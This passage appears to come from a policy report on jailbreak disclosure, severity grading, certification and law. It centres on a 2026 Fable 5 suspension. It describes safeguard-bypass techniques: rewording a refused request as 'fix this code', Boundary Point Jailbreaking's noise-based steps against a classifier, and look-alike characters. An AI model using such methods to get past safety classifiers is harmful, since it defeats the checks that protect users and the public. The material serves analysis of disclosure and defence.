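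A vendor could publish the criteria without publishing the test questions. It could state, for example, that a jailbreak counts as severe if it produces accurate answers to at least four of five secret questions, and let the specialist see the questions. The larger problem is that experts don't always agree on whether an answer is accurate, as FAR.AI's test showed, so an appeal might replace one debatable grade with another.

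Statistics may help customers more than the criteria would. Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws it has reported in other people's software and how many of them the maintainers have fixed. If vendors published the same figures for jailbreaks in their own models, along with how long each fix took, the insurer could compare vendors. It would have to interpret the totals carefully, because a vendor with a generous bounty will receive more reports than one with no channel for them.

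### A clearinghouse

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software vulnerabilities. It would accept reports year-round, grade them on one scale, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay a reward from a fund that developers contribute to, and release statistics on how quickly each developer had fixed its models.

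Sharing information about flaws between developers would help most with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued years ago that developers need a process for disclosing risks and remedies to one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since arranged an agreement under which members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can share such information. Outsiders can't tell how much the members share, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for figures on this.

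A clearinghouse would hold a collection of working jailbreaks, an obvious target for intruders. Longpre and colleagues recognise this danger in centralising reports, and it is one reason FLARE-AI stores nothing by default, but a clearinghouse that grades reports and manages embargoes would have to store them. It would also depend on money from the companies whose products it grades, and a developer that refused to join could ignore it.

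FLARE-AI already handles delivery, the easiest part of the job. It can send reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated fixes for decades. Extending this arrangement seems more practical than founding a new institution, at least for prompt injection and other flaws that resemble ordinary software bugs. Biological jailbreaks would still require specialists to judge the model's answers and secure storage for those answers.

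### Safe harbour

All of these proposals depend on researchers being willing to report what they find. Testing a jailbreak usually breaks the vendor's terms of use, because the researcher has to ask for forbidden answers. A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith or suspend their accounts. Longpre and colleagues consider this protection essential.

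Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the others, which is roughly 54 of the 264 vendors, or about a fifth. The rate is probably higher among policies that mention AI because those companies are more experienced and write more detailed policies. It doesn't mean that two-thirds of those vendors protect people who test jailbreaks.

Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its policy, but it decides for itself who acted in good faith. The same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so it isn't clear that the promise covers someone who e-mails one to the address provided. The promise also doesn't mention accounts, so a researcher could lose the API account they need for their work without Anthropic breaking its promise.

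A vendor could fix its safe harbour by adding a few sentences that name jailbreaks, protect researchers from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits, and let an independent person settle disputes about good faith. It couldn't protect researchers from prosecutors, or from laws against possessing certain images. Legislators aren't providing legal protection yet either. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a post on the Disclose.io blog, reports that none of ten US state bills on advanced AI contains a safe harbour for security research that uses AI.

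Some researchers might exploit a broad safe harbour by attacking a vendor and claiming it was research only after being caught. Vendors can limit this with the conditions they already set for ordinary security research, such as requiring researchers to stop once they have proven the flaw and to leave other people's data alone. They could also ask researchers to register a test account beforehand, which would make their traffic easier to distinguish from a real attack.

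An insurer whose claims assistant runs on another company's model could publish an address for reporting flaws and promise not to sue anyone who tests the assistant carefully. But each test prompt would reach the model's developer under the API key of the insurer or its reseller, and the insurer can't waive the developer's rules. Unless the developer agreed in advance, a researcher's tests might get the insurer's account suspended.

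## The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline for 19 days because of a disagreement about how serious one reported jailbreak was. Anthropic then published more about the model's safeguards than vendors usually do, so the case shows how much of such a disclosure outsiders can check.

### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. At launch, some of Fable 5's safeguards altered the model's behaviour on questions about AI research without notifying the user. By 11 June Anthropic had replaced these with a classifier, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

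Researchers at Amazon had meanwhile found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Feedbagel's *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that Amazon called administration officials on the Thursday night to share its findings. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* adds that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, made the call, and that officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos.

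On Friday 12 June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls, which are legal limits on giving technology to foreigners. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. An American insurer using Fable 5 would have lost access too.

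The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and the cloud hosts were to follow. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* announced that the model would return to Amazon's Bedrock cloud platform the next day.

### What Amazon found

Outsiders know the contents of Amazon's report mainly through Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and co-authored the international standards for disclosing security flaws. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic asked her to review the report.

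According to Moussouris in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned the output into scripts that test the repairs, which took several manual steps.

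Much of the dispute is about those scripts. A programmer can check a repair by running a script that gives the program the input that used to break it. The same script, run on an unrepaired copy, can demonstrate that the flaw is exploitable. Moussouris calls this everyday defensive work and denies that it bypassed a safeguard. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on Fable 5 writing "proofs of concept", the security term for such demonstrations. Both descriptions could fit the same script. The technique was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, because Fable 5 refused one wording and accepted another, but that doesn't show whether it was dangerous.

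Moussouris wanted the controls lifted, as did nearly 150 security leaders who signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. Moussouris acknowledged that the signatories hadn't read the report. Their signatures are good evidence that defenders valued the models, but little help in judging Amazon's findings.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight of the other models that Anthropic named could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to its Mythos-class models.

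The comparison is strong evidence that Amazon's particular examples gave attackers little new, but weaker evidence about the technique, because testing problems that Haiku 4.5 can solve doesn't show what more Fable 5 might do. Measuring that would require trying "fix this code" on harder software, with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic doesn't describe such a test. It also gives no success rates, so a weaker model may have needed many more attempts.

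### The administration's case

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. According to the analysis, the administration described the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", and the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

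One reasonable argument for acting quickly is that a broad jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given the public abilities that Anthropic had reserved for selected partners, and officials could hardly have established within a day how broad this one was. But that doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had fewer safeguards to get past. The reported worry about Chinese access explains that better. The administration also called Moussouris a "radical Democrat", which doesn't address the review.

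CNAS treated the severity of the jailbreak as unresolved. It noted that Anthropic had called the jailbreak narrow and said it was supported only by "verbal evidence", although Moussouris had read a written paper that Anthropic supplied. Both can be true if Anthropic meant the evidence that officials had given it.

For CNAS, the wider lesson was that jailbreaks will keep appearing and governments need a routine for judging them. One reason is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method that the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. It works even if the attacker learns only whether a prompt was blocked:

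1. The attacker adds random noise to a batch of harmful prompts until some get through.
2. The share that gets through serves as a score, and the attacker adjusts the attack text to raise it.
3. The attacker removes the noise little by little while keeping the score high, until readable prompts get through.

The attacker thus recovers the gradual feedback that a vendor tries to withhold by hiding its classifier's scores. Citing Fable 5's model card, CNAS reports that the institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

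Apostol Vassilev of NIST, lead author of the attack taxonomy, has now also proved that no finite set of safeguards can stop every harmful prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* A government that suspended a model over any jailbreak would therefore eventually have to suspend every model, though the proof doesn't imply that jailbreaks are easy to find.

### Four kinds of request and a safety margin

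After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted people |
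| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, though some false alarms occur |

Anthropic blocks so much of the third category to leave a "safety margin". Suppose a classifier rates requests from 0 to 100 and real danger begins at 60. If it blocks everything above 60, a wording that lowers a request's rating by ten points lets some dangerous requests through. If it blocks everything above 30, the same wording lets through only requests that would otherwise rate between 30 and 40, which are probably harmless. However, the lower threshold also blocks honest requests rated between 30 and 60. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it believes that the jailbreaks reported by 30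 June had unblocked only requests within the margin.

The list also includes topics these classifiers don't cover, though other classifiers block some of them. Fraud without malware is excluded, and so are attempts to make Claude reveal its system prompt, which Anthropic doesn't regard as a cybersecurity risk. An insurer worried about dishonest claimants, or about keeping its own system prompt secret, would need other protection.

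### The new classifier

While the model was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic expects any answer in the remaining cases to be too vague to help an attacker. It doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't apply the 3/*n* rule. The 99% figure also applies only to that technique, and an attacker would try others.

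The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, although Anthropic lists debugging and fixing known flaws as benign. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour couldn't be fixed without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, but the false alarms it describes show that doing so made the model worse, as Moussouris predicted. Anthropic hasn't published a false-alarm rate, so customers can't tell how much worse.

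Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they found both "extraordinarily strong". If so, testers in the same department that imposed the controls thought highly of the safeguards Amazon had bypassed. Resilient Cyber also says CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic reported only CAISI's general verdict.

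| Anthropic's statement | Who could check it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user | Outsiders | Resilient Cyber's writer asked about jailbreaks and ended up with Opus 4.8 |
| The classifiers follow the four categories | Outsiders, by sending examples | Customers can see a block but not the reason for it |
| No universal jailbreak was known on 30 June | Outsiders can look for one | FAR.AI reported in July that Fable 5's safeguards had held in its test |
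| The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases | Government testers | Only Anthropic's figure |
| CAISI found the safeguards extraordinarily strong | Government testers | Only Anthropic's account of the verdict |
| Weaker models reproduced Amazon's results | Anyone who has Amazon's report | No outside confirmation; Moussouris doesn't report repeating the tests |
| The new classifier causes more false alarms | Outsiders only in part, since the old one is gone | No outside confirmation of the size of the increase |

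The FAR.AI result comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. However, Resilient Cyber mentions that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have broken Fable 5 with look-alike characters and fictional stories.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later update that makes the biology classifier block many fewer harmless requests than it did at launch. This is good for biologists, but biology tests from before the update were run on a different product.

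### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic also published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, prepared with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

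| Axis | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output that significantly speeds up experts | Nothing beyond existing tools |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

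Graders add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it if the sum understates the danger, for example because no fix is in sight, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

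Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find only Log4Shell would have had a large capability gain at that time, on Anthropic's assumption that no other tool could find the flaw. Its breadth would have been zero because it works on only one flaw, so the sum might have looked too low. The graders could then have raised the level, since a new critical flaw in widely used software is one of the listed reasons to do so. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the same output from the same model is rated CJS-0.

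This is sensible, since graders who ignored existing tools would treat textbook examples as emergencies. But it makes a grade of little use without its date and the list of tools the graders used for comparison.

### Who sets the baseline and who grades

The severity rating of the jailbreak in Amazon's report depends on how Fable 5 is compared with weaker models. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline is CJS-0. But if a harder test showed that the technique unlocked flaws only Fable 5 could find, the same three-word request could score high on several axes. Under the draft, high scores on other axes can't make up for a mistaken zero on capability gain, though graders might still use their discretion to raise the rating.

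The baseline can also become circular, because it includes other companies' models. If anyone can trick two vendors' models into writing the same exploit, each vendor could score its own jailbreak as zero by pointing to the other's model, even though attackers would be worse off if both fixed the problem. A better baseline might count only what attackers could still do after every vendor had fixed its known jailbreaks.

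Discoverability has a similar weakness. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero, so a vendor's confidentiality rules can lower the grade without making the model safer. A criminal may still find the same trick independently. "Fix this code" reached officials in a private report, but it is also about as easy to guess as a jailbreak can be, and the draft gives such easily found techniques the highest score.

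Anthropic reviews reports about Fable 5, so it grades jailbreaks of its own product. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the rated companies will lack credibility and would prefer that it merge with OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The writer discloses being a founding member of that project. Other founding members come from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so a move to OWASP would reduce the vendors' influence but not remove it.

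CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry, so the vendor would no longer control the baseline. Three of CNAS's proposed axes roughly match Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, covers whether a jailbreak works in one exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task. Depth would matter to an insurer whose assistant can approve payments, because a jailbreak that fails after one reply can do less damage there than one that keeps working.

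Customers can't judge their exposure from a severity grade alone, even a good one, because exposure also depends on what the jailbroken model can reach, as Resilient Cyber points out. For years, US federal agencies used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines, until the government's cybersecurity agency replaced the scores with a method that also considers whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and what systems it affects.

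### Who sees the result

Anthropic promised to notify the government about significant jailbreaks and to let it test the new safeguards, but made no similar promise to customers. An insurer could therefore be using a model with an open CJS-3 jailbreak and not know it, unless Anthropic chose to publish the grade.

Government testing may not give customers much more information. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced AI in August but decided not to release it publicly. If officials test a model under that framework, outsiders won't know what requirements it had to meet.

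The idea of a shared scale has spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, had its own CVSS-style proposal by 10 November. The proposal grades jailbreaks by the capabilities they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy, criteria that closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. The Forum's involvement could bring in OpenAI, which Anthropic hadn't named among its drafting partners, but the companies being graded would still be writing the scale.

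## What certificates and laws require vendors to show

Vendors that grade jailbreaks of their own products also decide how much to tell customers about those jailbreaks. Certificates and laws limit some of this discretion, but so far neither has required the vendor of a commercial API to publish a measured attack success rate.

### What an assessor examines

American software buyers often ask vendors for a SOC 2 report. To produce one, an accounting firm examines the vendor's controls, meaning the routines that keep a service secure, against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type I report, the firm gives its opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. In a Type II report, it also tests whether they operated over a period of usually three to twelve months.

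Suppose a vendor lists a control requiring staff to review the jailbreak classifier's alerts every day. For a Type I report, the auditor would read the procedure and perhaps look at one completed review. For a Type II report, the auditor might pick 25 days from the past year and ask for the record of each. If all 25 records exist, the control passes. By the 3/*n* rule, staff could still have skipped up to about 12% of days. The auditor also learns nothing about jailbreaks that the classifier missed, because those produced no alert.

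ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages information security. An assessor checks that the company has identified its risks, chosen controls to deal with them, and fixed the problems its own reviews found. The standard lists 93 possible controls, and a company may leave out any that it can justify omitting. A certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

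ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. For example, a company needs processes for assessing how its AI could affect people and for testing its systems, but it doesn't need to reach any particular score in those tests.

Under all of these standards, the vendor chooses the scope, so it can have one product examined and leave out another. In a SOC 2 report, only the security criteria are required, and the vendor decides whether to add confidentiality, privacy, availability or the accuracy of processing. It may also leave out its suppliers' controls, so a reseller could have a clean SOC 2 report that doesn't cover the hosts it sends prompts to. The report must state any such exclusion.

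Reading a SOC 2 report usually requires a confidentiality agreement, because the report is meant for customers and others who know the service. Some vendors also publish a SOC 3 report, a shorter version that leaves out the individual tests and their results. ISO certificates are generally public, but they contain little more than the company's name, the scope and the dates, and the vendor keeps the assessor's findings. An insurer comparing two vendors' websites might see the same ISO badge on both, even if one vendor had its whole API assessed and the other only its head office.

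### Amazon's certificates, claim by claim

AWS, which runs Bedrock and the image-recognition service Rekognition, has ISO certificates and SOC 2 Type II reports, and publishes a list of the services each one covers. It also has a report under C5, a catalogue of cloud-security criteria from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

| Evidence | Existence | Coverage | Effectiveness | Currency |
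|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Yes, for the listed controls | Names the services, not a customer's settings | Shows that controls operated, not how many attacks they stop | Until the end of the audit period |
| C5 Type 2 | Yes, for the listed controls | Names the services, not a customer's settings | Shows that controls operated, not how many attacks they stop | Until the end of the audit period |
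| ISO/IEC 27001 | Yes, for the management process | Names the scope | No measurement | Three years, with yearly checks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, for the AI management process | Names the AI services | No measurement | Three years, with yearly checks |

The entries under "existence" cover the controls that the assessor examined. If AWS didn't include a jailbreak filter among those controls, the report isn't evidence that the filter exists. AWS's *Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue* describes C5 as helping organisations demonstrate security against "common cyber-attacks". Most controls against these attacks protect the infrastructure rather than the model.

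Coverage can differ between services from the same company. When AWS announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024, it named Bedrock, Textract, Transcribe and Q Business, but not Rekognition. An insurer that used Rekognition to analyze claimants' photographs would have gained no assurance about that service from the certificate. For an insurer using Bedrock, the certificate couldn't show whether the insurer had turned on the optional filters.

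A Type II report also starts to go out of date as soon as the audit period ends. Vendors often cover the gap by writing a "bridge letter" stating that the controls haven't changed significantly since then. The auditor doesn't check this letter. A new model released during the gap might not count as a change to the controls.

Certificates remain useful for the risks they address. Rödl & Partner (2025), an auditing and consulting firm, says that a C5 Type 2 report proves that a provider effectively implemented the requirements over a period, and that German law has required one for cloud services in health care since July 2025. Together AI's leaked credential and NEAR AI's missing password were ordinary failures of access control, which a good audit of this type might have found.

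### Schemes that address attacks on models

Germany, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA, an industry association) and the European standards body ETSI have each produced a scheme that covers adversarial examples and similar attacks.

| Scheme | Attack testing | Who checks | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 (Germany) | The vendor assesses robustness and adds safeguards | An auditor hired by the vendor | Customers who obtain the report |
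| STAR for AI (CSA) | The vendor answers questions about its controls | The vendor, then an outside assessor at a higher level | Anyone can read the answers, which needn't include test results |
| EN 304 223 (ETSI) | Compulsory under the standard | Preferably independent testers | Preferably the companies that deploy the system |

None of the three requires an attack test with a published result.

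AIC4, BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, is the closest fit to the insurer's needs. It lists image classification and language processing as typical uses. The vendor has to analyse what could go wrong if its model isn't robust and take measures to make it more robust. The audit report should tell customers what form of robustness the service has, how far the vendor ensures it, and what its limits are. An insurer could use those details to judge whether the vendor had considered doctored photographs or only blurred ones.

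However, the catalogue is voluntary, and no procedure exists for certifying that a vendor meets it. BSI, which wrote the criteria, doesn't choose the auditors or see their reports, and it leaves any remaining risk with the customer. It also calls how far anyone can audit robustness an "open question", and the varied results of the attack tests on image services support that view.

BSI has stopped updating AIC4 while international work on test methods continues, but it has kept updating C5, the general catalogue that AIC4 extends. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* dates the new version to 7 April 2026. The accounting firm KPMG reports that this version becomes binding for assessment periods from 1 June 2027. A vendor could soon hold an up-to-date C5 report and an AIC4 report based on criteria from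 2021.

CSA's AI Controls Matrix contains 243 control objectives, including some on the security of models. At the first level of CSA's STAR for AI programme, a vendor answers a questionnaire about these controls, and CSA publishes the answers in a registry. The second level adds outside assessment, including an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Because the registry is public, an insurer can compare vendors' answers without signing anything, but the answers are mostly claims that controls exist.

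ETSI published its standard in December 2025. It applies to systems that use deep neural networks, so it covers both image recognition and chatbots. In ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and much depends on which word appears:

- Developers shall design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, and shall limit attacks through any API they offer, for example by capping the rate of requests.
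- Developers shall test every model they release for security. They should use independent testers and should share the findings with the companies that deploy the model.
- Developers shall publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities.
- Developers should repeat the security tests after a major update, and should log changes to system prompts.

A vendor can therefore comply with the standard while testing its model in private and telling customers nothing about the results. It can also release a major update without testing it again as a new version. The requirement to publish a disclosure policy is stronger, and the many vendors without a reporting channel would fail it.

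Another provision could help customers. If developers find a threat that they can't resolve, they must tell the companies that deploy the system, which must tell their users. Prompt injection is such a threat, so a developer that follows the standard has to warn its customers about it. The insurer would count as a "system operator" under the standard, so it would have to test its claims assistant before launch, with the developer's support, and tell users before changing the model.

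In January 2026, ETSI was still developing a companion document on how to assess compliance, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Without a settled method of assessment, a vendor's statement that it follows the standard is mainly its own opinion.

### Legal duties in December 2026

Certification is voluntary. Vendors must comply with any law that covers them, but most of the new laws apply only to particular uses of AI or to the largest models. In the table, "ordinary image API" means one that labels objects or scores car damage.

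| Law | When it applies | What must be public | What authorities receive | Ordinary image API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | An entry in an EU database for most of the listed uses | Technical documents on request, serious incidents | Not covered unless it has a high-risk use |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 | A summary of the training data | Technical documents on request; for the most powerful models, serious incidents | Not covered |
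| EU AI Act: sexual images | Since 2 December 2026 | Nothing about the safeguards | Evidence during an investigation | Image generators only |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Critical safety incidents, risks from internal use | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Safety incidents | Not covered |
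| US executive order | Since 2 June 2026 | Nothing | Early access to models, if the developer agrees | Not covered |

The original AI Act would have applied most duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which cites delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. The law firm Cooley notes that the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

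### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 15 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's output can change in unwanted ways with or without an attacker. For example, a damage-scoring model might misread a photograph because the lighting was poor or because someone deliberately altered the image. The Act mainly covers unintended errors under robustness and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. The attacks it names include adversarial examples, attacks on training data and attempts to extract confidential information.

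The vendor must take measures against these attacks where appropriate, but Article 15 sets no maximum success rate for them. European standards bodies are drafting a standard to fill in the details. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* describes objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is good enough. Until the standard is final, vendors could differ widely on what counts as an adequate defence.

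Vendors will also have to tell customers, in the instructions for use, the level of robustness and cybersecurity they tested the system for. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, they must upload those instructions to a public database, with exceptions such as policing and border control. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a published attack test. A vendor might still meet the requirement with a general description, because the Act doesn't prescribe an attack, a number of attempts or a unit of measurement.

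The list will cover few image services. It includes systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by biometric traits or infer their emotions, but exempts checking that a person's face matches their passport. In insurance, it includes only pricing and risk assessment for life and health cover, so a tool that scores damaged cars isn't covered. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the classification this summer, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, and these may clarify some borderline cases.

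If a vendor puts a face-recognition API on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once the vendor significantly changes its design. If the API is meant for public authorities, the vendor must comply by August 2030 even without a design change. A vendor could therefore keep selling a weak older model to private customers without meeting Article 15.

Customers may also get some influence over their suppliers. If the insurer started selling health cover and built a pricing tool on another company's model, it would be the provider of a high-risk system. The two companies would then have to agree in writing on the information and technical access the insurer needs to comply, which could include attack-test results. The European Parliament and Council added fines for breaking this rule. Vendors also have a related duty to help companies that turn an existing system into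 a high-risk one, but the Parliament and Council let them avoid it by clearly ruling out such use beforehand.

The amendment also confirms that a high-risk system can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital parts. Vendors therefore don't have to prove the same thing twice, but the quality of the evidence on adversarial examples will depend on how thoroughly assessors consider them under a law written for digital products in general.

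### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. All developers of these models must publish a summary of their training data and prepare technical documents for the authorities and for companies that build on the models.

Article 55 adds duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must run and document adversarial tests, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. They don't have to publish the tests. Because the duties apply to the model's developer, they give the insurer little information about which safeguards a separate cloud host runs.

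The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, and those safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. They publish a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove details that would weaken security or reveal trade secrets. The AI Office may therefore see jailbreak results that a model's customers don't.

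Incident reports also go to the authorities. Under the code, a developer has five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of its weights, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days in most cases, 10 days if someone dies, and two days for the most disruptive incidents. It took effect in August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it doesn't seem to cover any systems yet. Once those rules apply, vendors that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model will generally report to the AI Office, which passes the information to national authorities.

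Customers learn more if the AI Office takes action over such a system. The amendment lets it inspect a company's offices, order access to the system and appoint outside experts. If it finds a violation, it must publish the company's name and the main content of its decision.

### Image generators

Since 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act has directly required safeguards on some image services. It bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban covers tools built for this purpose. It also covers general image generators if users can reliably get such images from them without major technical changes and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

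The European Parliament and Council mention refusal training, filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards. Safeguards must reflect the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Providers must also consider foreseeable ways to bypass them, so a provider that tested only ordinary requests and not jailbreaks would have a weak defence. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

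This duty requires safeguards that work, which goes further than most of the documents and certificates described so far. Midjourney, which disclosed almost nothing about protection to the Stanford researchers, must now meet it if it offers its service in the EU. But it doesn't have to publish its evidence, and a customer can't tell from outside whether a provider has tested its filters.

Providers must also correct misuse that others observe or report. A provider that sent only an automatic reply to such reports, as SpaceXAI did to Barton-Cooper, would now face legal risk.

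### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires the most of those with over $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

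Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, so readers can see that something is missing. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that published an invented figure for its biology safeguards could therefore face a penalty in California.

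However, "catastrophic" means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, through a route such as biological weapons or a large cyberattack. A prompt injection that made an insurer overpay 1,000 claims would fall far below that threshold. The law also requires a developer to report a theft of model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, whereas the European code covers the theft itself.

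Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. State law exempts these reports from public-records requests. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary, which may help researchers see trends. Customers won't be able to use it to choose a vendor because it will be anonymised.

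New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Both laws could still change. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws.

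Anthropic would probably not have had to file an incident report in California over the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline. Amazon's researchers reported what the model could be made to do, and nobody claimed that it had hurt anyone. The incident rules mainly cover harm that has already happened, but a customer deciding whether to keep using a model also needs to know about serious flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

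### The executive order and its clearinghouse

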